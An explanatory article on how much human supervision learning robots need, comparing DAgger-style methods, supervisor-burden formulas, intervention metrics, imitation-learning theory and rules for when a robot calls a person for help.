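# How much human intervention a learning agent needs

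## What intervening means and what it costs

A learning agent is a robot or program that changes how it acts as it receives data or reward. It acts badly at first, and even after long training it runs into situations that the training never covered. Its builders therefore usually keep a human supervisor at hand to watch it, correct it, or answer its requests for help. The supervisor's time is expensive, and it limits how many agents one person can look after. Much of the evidence on how much intervention agents need comes from robotics experiments with cars and with robot arms that insert, fold and thread things.

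Any estimate of how much human intervention a learning agent needs depends on what counts as intervening and which parts of the supervisor's time are included. Researchers differ on both, and sometimes use the same word for different things.

### A ring and a peg

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of supervising a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The ring starts in a random position, the peg stands in a fixed place, and a person at a keyboard can steer the arm when it goes wrong. At each time step the program reads the *state*, which here means the angles of the arm's joints and the position and orientation of the ring. It then outputs an *action*, which can shift, rotate, open or close the gripper. The rule that picks an action from what the agent observes is the *policy*. One attempt, or *episode*, lasts at most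 175 steps. Most steps tolerate small errors, since the gripper can wander a little while crossing empty space, but grasping the ring and fitting it over the peg require precision.

The policy can come from *imitation learning*, which means copying demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues had a person steer the arm through the task 30 times, which gave 2,687 pairs of a state and the action the person took in it, about 90 per demonstration. A neural network trained on those pairs learns to output the person's action when given a similar state.

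*Reinforcement learning* can do without the demonstrator. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to seat window panels in a wall opening, with a reward of 1 for a seated window and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts by moving at random almost never earns the 1, so it has almost nothing to learn from. It also has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is a problem if the mistake breaks the window. Like many robotics groups, Jin and colleagues combined the two methods, training the arm first to copy demonstrations and then to practise for reward.

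Copying has its own flaw, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard account of it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs a system receives in use resemble its training data. A policy breaks that assumption because its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose the copied policy brings the gripper to the peg a few millimetres too far left. The demonstrator never did that, so the training data contain no such state and the network's output there is close to a guess. A poor guess leads to a less familiar state, where the next guess is worse. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. On the ring task, a purely copied policy succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts, although Hoque and colleagues had given it extra demonstration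 data to match the supervision that the other methods received. More demonstrations of the same good behaviour help little because they don't cover the states that follow a mistake, so somebody has to show the agent what to do once it has gone slightly wrong.

### Relabelling, takeover, blocking

One way is to let the agent make mistakes and afterwards tell it the correct action for the states it reached, without taking control. This is called relabelling, and Ross and colleagues based their algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) on it. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy on the demonstrations. That policy then acts, and for every state s it visits, the expert supplies the action they would have taken, π*(s), where π* is the expert's policy. The program adds the new pairs (s, π*(s)) to all the earlier data, trains the next policy on the whole collection,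 and repeats the process with that policy. At the end it keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. After a round or two, the data include states where the gripper is a few millimetres too far left, along with the actions that correct it.

DAgger can also execute the expert's action on a random fraction of steps, with that fraction shrinking each round. Ross and colleagues found that the plain version, in which the learner acts alone after the first round, often did best.

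Relabelling yields one correct action per visited state, so a single attempt at the ring can produce up to 175 labels. A program can easily supply that many, as one did for the *Super Mario Bros.* half of the 2011 experiments. A human expert is slower and, according to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), less accurate than one might expect. People steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. If their actions reach the car only on some steps, or never, this feedback is disrupted. They feel a lag and start to overcorrect, and the overcorrections go into the training set. In the paper's driving experiments, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues hypothesise that deteriorating labels caused this, but they did not measure label quality directly.

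Their alternative was takeover, in which the supervisor controls the agent for an unbroken stretch of steps. The task was to weave a car between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In the real vehicle, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel, drove back to a safe position, and pressed a button to return control to the policy. Only the steps under the expert's control went into the training data. A takeover therefore provides a recovery, a connected sequence of states and actions that leads out of trouble, but no labels for the steps when the supervisor only watched.

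Some groups keep more data than that. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) correct household robots through a pair of hand-guided control arms. For every step, they store both the action the robot carried out and the one its policy had proposed. They also label the 15 frames before each takeover separately, which is useful because a supervisor generally steps in a moment after things have started to go wrong. In their comparison of training recipes, though, the best final results came from training only on the demonstrations and the corrections, as Kelly and colleagues had done.

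Blocking produces a different sort of information. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) put a person between a reinforcement learner and an Atari game. At every step the agent proposed an action. If the person judged it catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even once and even during training, they sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The record consists of each state, each proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. This record shows which actions are forbidden but very little about which permitted actions are good. A reinforcement learner can still learn the task because it also receives rewards, whereas a pure imitator could not learn the task from this record.

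Blocking requires less skill from the supervisor than the other two do. Saunders and colleagues picked catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, so the supervisor had to recognise the danger but not play the game well. Blocking does require unbroken attention, because a step marked "not blocked" is treated as safe, and that label is unreliable if the supervisor was looking elsewhere. A human watched every frame for the first four and a half hours of training, with the game slowed down to make that possible.

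Methods also differ in who decides when the supervisor should intervene. In *human-gated* supervision, the supervisor watches and makes that decision. In *agent-gated* supervision, which robotics papers call robot-gated, the agent or a detector attached to it decides when to call the supervisor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the choice among expert labels, robot requests and human takeover as a trade-off among coverage, safety and expert effort. Researchers measure expert effort less consistently than the other two.

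### Watching, switching, acting

A supervisor spends time watching the agent for trouble, switching in and out of control, and acting, either by steering or by supplying an answer. Switching in begins when the supervisor decides to step in or is called, and lasts until they have useful control; switching out is the same process in reverse.

The formula most often used for the cost comes from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, a paper by largely the same Berkeley group as the ring experiment. It reads

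B = L·C + D

where B is the *supervisor burden* over an episode, C is the number of times control changes hands in either direction, L is the time one change costs, and D is the number of actions the supervisor takes. The unit throughout is the time it takes to carry out one action. In the paper, C and D are expected values, averages over many episodes. L stands for several quite ordinary things: breaking off other work, walking over to the robot, getting hold of the controls, and working out what is going on.

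Their example shows why L needs its own term. If a supervisor takes over ten times, for two actions each, that makes twenty switches and twenty actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. If they take over twice, for ten actions each, there are still twenty actions but only four switches, so the burden is 4L + 20. The two burdens would be equal if switching took no time. But if one switch takes as long as ten actions, which is plausible for someone who has to cross a room, the totals are 220 and 60. A few long interventions can therefore be a much smaller burden than many short ones with the same amount of steering.

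The ThriftyDAgger paper defines the burden as B = C·(L + I), where C counts only takeovers, I is the average number of supervisor actions per takeover, and L covers switching to supervisor control and back. Both versions give the same answer if used consistently. But putting the first paper's one-way L into the ThriftyDAgger formula gives 10L + 20 for ten takeovers of two actions each, which omits half the switching burden.

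Neither formula has a term for watching the agent. That was reasonable because they were designed for agent-gated supervision, where the supervisor does other work until the agent calls. Their designers also assumed that the task can pause while control passes between the agent and the supervisor, which is true of handling a crumpled cloth on a table but not of driving a car in traffic.

The formula makes human-gated supervision look less demanding than it is, because B does not include the work of watching. A supervisor who is already watching, with a hand near the controls, can take over almost immediately, so L is close to zero and B is little more than D. Ai and colleagues designed their control arms to make this possible. The arms follow the robot's movements while the policy is in charge, and a touch on the grip transfers command at once.

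In an invented but plausible example, an agent runs for 10,000 steps and the supervisor takes over ten times for ten steps each, so 1% of the steps are under human control. If the supervisor watches throughout and each switch to or from human control counts as one step, B is 20 + 100 = 120, which leaves out the 9,900 steps spent watching. If the supervisor works elsewhere and each switch counts as 50 steps, B is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. The second arrangement is about nine times as burdensome by the formula, but it takes far less of the supervisor's time, provided that the agent calls when it should.

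### What the usual figures leave out

The most common measure is the intervention rate, the share of the agent's steps that are under human control. *Easy-IIL* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as human actions divided by all actions in the dataset, and measures felt workload separately with a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) uses the same name for a measure that counts every step on which an intervention is active, and its examples of an intervention are the robot stopping or asking for help. A robot that stopped and waited for ten minutes would score high on that measure even if nobody did anything. Even under the usual definition, a rate of 1% may mean one calm takeover or a hundred frantic ones, and it leaves out time spent watching. In *Mulligan* (2026), which deals with robots that learn while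 doing useful work, an operator supervised all 1,009 data-collection episodes on three real tasks, but the burden it reports is the share of frames under human control.

Counting takeovers has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how long they last. In the ring experiment, Hoque and colleagues set an *intervention budget* of 1%, a limit fixed in advance on how often the robot may call the human. The budget doesn't limit how long the person then controls the arm. Successful training episodes averaged 0.88 takeovers, 43.6 human actions and 60.0 robot actions, so a person was steering for about 42% of the steps. SafeDAgger, an older agent-gated method in the same comparison, called the human more than four times as often (3.89 takeovers per episode) but used less than half as many human actions (19.8). On these averages, the method with fewer takeovers is less of a burden only if switching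 to the human and back is more burdensome than about eight steps of steering, so the person at the keyboard might well prefer SafeDAgger even though it interrupts more.

*AURA* (2026), on shared control of robots that travel through cities, measures how often the human takes over separately from how long the human is in control. When its simulated human keeps control for one, two or three seconds per takeover instead of a fifth of a second, takeovers become less frequent because one long takeover replaces several short ones, but the time under human control rises.

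A count of human actions or labels ignores switching, so it is less solid than it looks. The counted actions may also not come from a person. In LazyDAgger's benchmark simulations, a trained program played the supervisor, which is a sensible way to compare algorithms but doesn't show how much of a person's working day supervision would take. A label count can also leave out work that people did. Kelly and colleagues compared their methods at matched numbers of expert labels, 10,000 to begin with and about 2,000 more per round. In the test car, a safety driver monitored the vehicle at all times while a second person supplied the driving, but the comparison doesn't include either person's hours.

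Minutes can be the most misleading measure of intervention, because they can leave out the time a person spends watching. Jin and colleagues report that their window-fitting policy reached 100% success with 12 to 15 minutes of "cumulative installer supervision" in three hours of training. That total counts only the steps on which the installer had control. But the installer was supposed to step in on visible cues, such as stalled progress, a vanishing gap on one side of the panel, or repeated failed attempts at insertion, which requires watching the screen. Jin and colleagues do print the three hours beside the minutes, and they treat the minutes as a proxy for the supervision burden. In the easier of their two experiments, takeovers had nearly stopped after half an hour, so perhaps the installer could have left then, though they could only have known that afterwards.

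Ai and colleagues are more explicit than most about what they measure. Over four rounds of correction, the number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of frames under human control by 69.5%, and the time under human control by 72.0%. The first and last figures imply that the average takeover also became shorter, by roughly a quarter. They state that these figures cover only active takeover, that operators supervised throughout, and that they have yet to measure total operator time. Each round had 25 episodes, so the operator probably had to be present for almost as long in the fourth round as in the first.

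Human effort can also move from the control arms to other tasks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that takeovers may fall while total oversight rises, if people now spend their time labelling outcomes, auditing, maintaining the automatic checks and approving changes. Measurements taken at the controls would miss all of this work.

*Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a study can count all of an operator's time, including quiet stretches. One operator oversaw four robots while a software agent did the routine rescuing, and 600 recorded runs took six to seven hours of the operator's time. Collecting 600 ordinary human demonstrations took 64 person-hours, though the demonstrations themselves averaged 0.04 hours each, or 24 hours in total. Even a careful log of the time people spent controlling the robots would have missed the other 40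 hours of work, when no demonstration was being recorded.

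## How many corrections imitation needs in theory

Theorists of imitation learning estimate how far a learner falls short of its expert and how quickly that gap shrinks as the expert supplies more data. They have reached opposite conclusions about whether corrections help the learner more than additional demonstrations, mostly because they measure the expert's effort in different units.

### How mistakes compound

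Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). A copied policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them, which for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 is one mistake per attempt. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can instead grow in proportion to T²ε, because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after that.

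With these numbers T²ε is 100, the maximum possible for 100 steps, and a policy with this error rate can fail completely. On a walk along a cliff edge, for example, one wrong step ruins everything that follows. A policy that always goes wrong at the first step, but would get the other 99 right, has an average error rate of 1% and loses the whole walk. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the steps, the policy is still on the path after t steps with probability 0.99^t. Summing the probabilities of having fallen gives an average of 37 ruined steps out of 100, which is 37 times as many as if each mistake affected only its own step.

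Ross and colleagues proved that if a policy is trained on the states it reaches itself, as in DAgger, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the task. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance of a wrong action at that step, and over T steps these changes add up to at most uTε. If the expert can always recover from a mistake so that it adds at most 2 to the total cost, the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 is 2. On the cliff edge, u is close to 100, and the bound is no better than the one for copying.

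The two bounds measure ε in different states, and an error rate of 1% is probably harder to reach in the states the learner visits. DAgger's guarantee also assumes that some candidate policy does well across all the states that successive learners visit. In its simplest form, it assumes unlimited attempts in every round. If each round has only a few attempts, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with u²T², which is 40,000 for u = 2 and T = 100 before any constants. No robotics group works on that scale, and *Physical AI* cautions that the bounds do not guarantee performance from finite data. The bounds explain why corrections help, but they take the error rate as given and do not show how many corrections are needed to reduce it to 1%.

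### Counting whole demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out the loss directly from the amount of expert data. "Behavior cloning" is the field's name for plain copying, and newer papers write H, for horizon, for the number of steps. The expert in their main analysis always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner chooses among B candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own (this B has nothing to do with supervisor burden). The total return of an attempt lies between 0 and R. After N complete demonstrations, the return that copying loses is at most on the order of

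R · log B / N

The number of steps, H, does not appear in this formula. Earlier analyses gave RH·log B / N, which grows with the square of H when each step can earn up to 1, because R then equals H.

The improvement comes from looking at whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert in a fraction p of attempts. The chance that N demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, one can be 95% confident that every candidate still consistent with the data departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of attempts. An attempt with a departure can lose at most R. Because learner and expert behave identically until the first departure, p is the same whichever of them is acting, so this bound also holds when the learner acts alone.

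This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Suppose a policy is wrong on 1% of steps in a 100-step task. If its errors are scattered, about 63% of demonstrations contain one, and ten demonstrations will almost certainly expose it. If it is wrong throughout 1% of attempts and perfect in the rest, exposing it takes far more demonstrations, but it can lose at most 1% of the return. The older calculation combined the large loss that scattered errors can cause with the difficulty of detecting concentrated ones, although no single policy has both.

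Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this result in general. For any N and H, there is a task with two states and two actions in which every method, including those that query the expert during the learner's own attempts, loses at least some constant times H/N. The agent stays in its starting state for the whole attempt. If one of the two states comes up only about once in N attempts, the expert may never get a chance to show the right action there, and the learner cannot move there to ask. A wrong action loses only that step's reward, so this limit applies to interactive methods even when the agent can easily recover from mistakes.

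That statement applies to the worst case, and the same paper describes tasks where the advantage of interaction can be arbitrarily large. In one, the expert's first action is very hard to predict but easy to correct at the second step, so an interactive learner doesn't need to learn to predict it. Another has a state that the expert never visits, but from which a learner could immediately tell which policy the expert follows. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

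Two conditions matter more in practice. First, the learner has to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, log B grows with H, and DAgger regains its advantage. Second, the expert has to be consistent. If its actions are partly random, the loss can shrink no faster than 1/√N for both interactive and plain methods.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the loss from copying did not grow as the task got longer. It did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. They gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy, but a robot learning from a person may not be able to represent the person's policy.

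### Counting single labels

A complete demonstration is a convenient unit for proofs, but a person who relabels an attempt of 1,000 steps has to give 1,000 answers. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the answers. In the December 2025 version of their paper, the learner completes an attempt, the algorithm picks one of the visited states at random, the expert supplies the right action for that state alone, and the policy changes before the next attempt. After N such labels the loss is at most on the order of

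μH · log B / N

where μ measures *recoverability*: it is the most return that one wrong step can lose if the expert acts from then on. It plays the same role as u, with returns in place of costs.

The definition printed in the paper has the wrong sign. V(s) is the return the expert expects from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return if the agent first takes action a and the expert then continues. Li and Zhang require that Q(s, a) − V(s) never exceed μ. With an optimal expert, no action improves on the expert's, so that difference is never above zero and even the cliff edge would count as perfectly recoverable. Foster and colleagues use the correct difference, V(s) − Q(s, a). The printed form would be correct if V and Q measured loss instead of return, and the argument holds once the sign is reversed.

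Suppose an interactive label takes c times as much effort as one step of an ordinary demonstration. The effort spent on N interactive labels could then produce cN/H demonstrations, and a learner that copies those loses on the order of RH·log B / (cN). Interaction has a better guarantee than this when c is less than R/μ.

For example, suppose R = 1,000, H = 1,000 and log B = 10, and the agent should lose no more than 10 units of return. Ignoring constants, copying needs 1,000 demonstrations, or a million labelled steps. If μ = 10, interaction needs 10,000 labels, so it takes less total effort unless each label takes more than 100 times the effort of a demonstrated step. If μ = 1,000, a single wrong step can lose everything, and interaction also needs a million labels. It would then save effort only if an interactive label took less effort than a demonstrated step, which Li and Zhang do not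 expect. Because μ is a maximum over all states, one dangerous state makes it large, however rarely the agent goes there. If a mistake cannot be undone, a label given afterwards comes too late, and the agent would have to ask a mentor before acting.

Some of this saving has little to do with correcting mistakes. In the two-state task, 1,000 steps of demonstration repeat the same answer 1,000 times, so a single label per attempt is just as informative. If a demonstrator could provide only one step per attempt, that would save as much without any interaction.

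The calculation also leaves out the time and risk of the learner's own attempts. In the example with μ = 10, the learner makes 10,000 attempts of 1,000 steps each to collect its 10,000 labels. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot taking ten steps a second would have to move without a break for nearly twelve days, making its mistakes on real objects.

### The locomotion tests

Li and Zhang tested the idea on four simulated locomotion tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, with episodes of 1,000 steps. A trained network served as the expert. On several tasks, learning from one label per attempt matched or beat copying with half as many labels. The gains were small on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks.

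These results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts more than its size. The price ratios Li and Zhang discuss for these tasks are 2 or 3, far below 100, and because a program supplied the labels, the experiments don't measure what a human answer costs. The label budgets were also small compared with the length of an episode. In a follow-up comparison on the same tasks, Li and Zhang allowed 400 labels on Ant and Hopper and 1,200 on the other two. They revealed the expert's steps in order, so on Ant and Hopper the copying learner saw less than half of one demonstration, while the interactive learner's labels came from hundreds of separate attempts. That variety may explain part of the interactive learner's advantage. Runs with up to 4,000 labels showed similar trends.

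In these tests, labelling every step of the learner's attempts, as the original DAgger does, worked worse than labelling one step per attempt, and in many cases worse than plain copying. Early in training the learner soon gets into hopeless situations, and the expert then labels hundreds of steps there. The difference was smaller on Hopper and Walker2D, where an attempt ends when the robot falls. Li and Zhang suggest a compromise of perhaps 50 labels per attempt, which would also interrupt a human expert far less often.

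Another mismatch between the proofs and the tests is that the proofs cover a finite set of actions, whereas a walking robot's joint commands vary continuously. Rounding the commands to a finite set only partly solves this. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding adds its own error, which can grow in proportion to H and remains no matter how many demonstrations the expert provides.

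*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) provides a stronger comparison of labels, using a robot that retrieves objects from dense clutter. It trained one policy on 26,373 labels from attempts controlled by a teacher, and another, with DAgger, on the same number of labels from states that the learner had reached. The first succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes and the second in 87.8%. With 111,555 labels each, the first approach reached only 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7%. The teacher's attempts averaged only about 13 usable labels each, so learner-visited states can evidently matter a great deal even in a short task. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round of corrections, and each later round added two percentage points or less.

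Demonstrations and corrections can also work better together than either does alone. Li and Zhang construct a task in which the agent moves along a cliff edge and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope takes it to a rest area that the expert never visits. An agent trained only on demonstrations gets stuck there because none of them cover it. An agent that learns only from corrections keeps falling off the cliff and seldom gets far enough to ask about anything else. If demonstrations have already covered the cliff edge, the agent needs at most three corrections to match the expert with probability at least one half. The example is artificial, but robotics groups commonly use demonstrations first and corrections afterwards.

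### Experts who slip, learners that are too small

Several papers from 2026 each drop one of the assumptions behind these counts, and two of them find that interaction helps much more. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who slips with probability η at each step, taking an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to match what the expert would achieve without slipping. The number of demonstrations that copying needs can then grow like 1/(1 − η)^H. For a task of 100 steps, slips on 1% of steps nearly triple the number. Slips on 10% of steps multiply it by about 38,000, and only about one demonstration in 38,000 would be free of slips.

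With interaction, the number of rounds grows at most with the square of H. The learner chooses its own path, so a mistake by the teacher corrupts one label but not the whole attempt. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that learned to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The teacher had a 0.2 probability of making an error at each output, and everything it produced after its first error was noise. Models trained by copying the teacher or by the standard interactive method learned nothing from more than a million interactions with it. Models trained with the researchers' own interactive method reached perfect accuracy.

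It is doubtful whether this carries over to human supervisors. The analysis assumes that the expert makes mistakes equally often when acting and when labelling, but Kelly and colleagues suspected that this was not true of their drivers. If people label less accurately than they act, some of the advantage disappears, and how much depends on the quality of their corrections.

The learner may also be unable to represent the expert's policy, for instance because its network is too small. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show that an interactive learner only has to be able to represent the expert's value function, the Q(s, a) above, which scores each action assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the policy, for example if the expert chooses in some complicated way among equally good actions. They also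 prove that no method can achieve the same from demonstrations alone without further assumptions. In their simulations, their method's advantage over copying and over DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, their guarantee is not a practical estimate of the number of corrections, because the number of expert queries in it grows with H⁵, a factor of ten billion for 100 steps.

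*Learning When to Stop* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, by letting the agent stop when it should no longer trust its imitation. If no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, the guarantee weakens gradually as the best candidate becomes more likely to depart from the expert at some point in an attempt.

### The price of a takeover

All the label counts above assume that the expert answers questions about single states. Most human supervisors of robots instead take over for a stretch, and Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective driving may take less effort than separate answers for each state in it. They leave accounting for this difference to future work. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies a setting closer to what supervisors do, in which the expert presses an emergency stop when something bad happens. The learner starts from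 a partly competent policy and must infer good behaviour from the timing of the stops. The experiments include human reaction delay.

A rough calculation shows how much the form of the intervention matters. If the supervisor works elsewhere and each change of control takes as long as L = 50 actions, a single answer takes as long as 50 + 1 + 50 = 101 actions. That cancels the hundredfold advantage of interactive labels in the example with μ = 10. A ten-step takeover takes as long as 110 actions and yields ten labels, or 11 actions per label, which would leave interaction well ahead. But only the first of those labels belongs to a state that the learner reached by itself. The expert steered into the other nine, so Li and Zhang's bound does not cover them.

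## Who decides when the human steps in

A long takeover yields more labels for the time it takes than a short one, but it also has to begin at the right moment. In human-gated supervision, the person picks that moment. In agent-gated supervision, it is picked by a *gate*, a rule that computes a score at every step and calls the supervisor when the score is too high. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks on robot policies, a gate must call early enough to avoid failures but selectively enough to limit human effort. Experimenters can easily count the calls a gate makes. The main objection to gates concerns the calls they should have made but didn't, which are harder to count.

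### A driver who watches

In HG-DAgger, the human-gated method that Kelly and colleagues tested on cars, the driver decides when to take over without following a formula, and can use information that the policy lacks. The driver saw the road, while the policy received seven numbers covering the car's position, heading, speed and distances to the lane edges and nearest obstacles. The driver has to watch constantly, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

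Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to test whether the policy's uncertainty could have predicted them. The policy was an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks that all learn the same task. When the networks' outputs vary widely, the training data probably contained few similar states. They call the size of this variation the policy's doubt. Their program recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of those records. In simulation, the trained policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold, and about 7.5 when it started from states above it.

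Doubt therefore helps predict danger. But drives that began in states the threshold marks as safe still had 0.6 collisions per kilometre, which would be a very poor record for any car. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy. They left using it to decide when the human steps in for future work.

### Predicting disagreement

Two years earlier, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) had replaced the watching driver with a classifier. In its algorithm, SafeDAgger, a supervisor first drives a simulated racing car. For each camera image, the program compares the supervisor's steering angle with the one the policy would have chosen. Steering angles range from −1 to 1, and the program labels an image "unsafe" if the two angles differ by more than 0.05, as they did for about a fifth of the first training images.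 A second, small network learns to predict this label from the policy network's internal features, so once trained it doesn't need the supervisor's angle. The supervisor then drives whenever the small network predicts "unsafe", and only those images are added to the training set. The program retrains both networks and starts another round.

With this gate, even a policy trained purely by copying drove its test laps perfectly, with the supervisor in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds the policy no longer needed the gate. The supervisor was a program that knew the exact positions of the other cars and took control instantly. A person would need some warning, so it is encouraging that Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend in one further run, in which the classifier had to predict disagreement a second ahead. Their measure of disagreement covers only steering,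 though, so a policy that steers well but fails to brake would count as safe.

SafeDAgger's takeovers can be very short because the same prediction starts and ends them. As soon as the classifier's output falls below one half, perhaps after a step or two, the policy gets control back, and it may need help again immediately. LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, uses different tests to start and end a takeover. The classifier still triggers the takeover. Once the supervisor is in control, the program can compare the supervisor's actual action with the policy's proposal, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 avoids constant switching in the same way. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the data cover more of the surrounding states.

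On three simulated locomotion tasks, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, or 60% on average, and its policies performed at least as well. The supervisor was again a program. Each takeover lasts longer with LazyDAgger, so whether it would save a person time depends on L, the time one switch takes. According to the burden formula, it would save time at any L on the first task, but on the second and third only if L exceeds 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively.

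In the physical test, a human supervised a robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policy didn't learn during this test, so the results reflect only the switching rules. In ten trials each, the copied policy never succeeded alone, SafeDAgger's rule led to two successes and LazyDAgger's to eight. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times in total against SafeDAgger's 53, but needed 43 human actions against 34. It therefore burdened the human less, unless a switch takes less than about a quarter of the time of an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot carried on instead of calling the human, although its action differed greatly from the right one.

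### Novelty and risk

The same group then argued that disagreement is a poor measure of danger. A gripper crossing empty space can stray from the person's path without harm, but a small deviation during a grasp can ruin the attempt. Hoque and colleagues therefore based ThriftyDAgger's gate on two other scores.

*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a state is. Five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the human data, propose an action. Novelty is the variance of their proposals, averaged over the components of the action. *Risk* is

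Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will reach the goal by itself after taking action a in state s, slightly discounted for delay. (In the theory of recoverability, Q assumes that the expert continues. Here the robot does.) Risk can be high in a perfectly familiar state, for instance when the ring is wedged against the side of the peg. The robot calls the person if either score exceeds its threshold.

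The supervisor names a budget α, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the (1 − α) quantile of each score across all the states the robot has visited so far. With a 1% budget and 5,000 visited states, 50 lie above each threshold. Either score can trigger a call, so the total can exceed the budget. In the ring experiment, the person took over 84 times in 5,847 robot-controlled steps, or 1.4%. Control returns to the robot once its proposals are close to the person's actions and its risk is below the median of the visited states. This strict condition makes the takeovers long.

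All the interactive methods in the ring experiment started from the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, with a person at the keyboard. The table also includes two versions of ThriftyDAgger with one score removed.

| Method | Takeovers per successful training episode | Human actions per successful training episode | Takeovers in all 10,000 steps | Human actions in all 10,000 steps | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 |
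|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 334 | 1,540 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 82 | 996 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 124 | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 60 | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 87 | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 84 | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |

Without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger, and 24 each for SafeDAgger and plain copying. Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests for help are as informative as the takeovers an expert in the task would choose.

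The amount of human data could explain part of the gap. ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from 4,153 human actions during the takeovers, while HG-DAgger's learned from 1,705. LazyDAgger and the version without risk had nearly equal amounts of human data, and they did equally well. But quantity can't explain everything, because the version without novelty had more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse.

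On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, HG-DAgger succeeded 56 times and ThriftyDAgger 52, although ThriftyDAgger had again collected far more human actions (4,196 against 2,858). The amounts were closer in a physical test, where a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger used 347 human actions and succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, while HG-DAgger used 301 and succeeded in 10 of 15. Together, these results suggest that ThriftyDAgger chooses when the human steps in about as well as a person who watches all the time, which is very useful if the person can do something else in between, but there is only weak evidence that it chooses better.

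### The break-even point

Fewer, longer takeovers pay off only if switching is expensive. With L as the cost of a round trip from robot to person and back, the burdens per successful training episode are

ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6

LazyDAgger: 1.46L + 13.2

They are equal when 0.58L = 30.4, so L ≈ 52 steps. Against SafeDAgger, the break-even is about 8 steps. People using the same keyboard controls in the group's three-robot study took about two seconds per action, so 8 steps is about 16 seconds and 52 steps is roughly a minute and three quarters. A supervisor who has to come from another room might well lose that long at each takeover, but one who only has to change screens would not.

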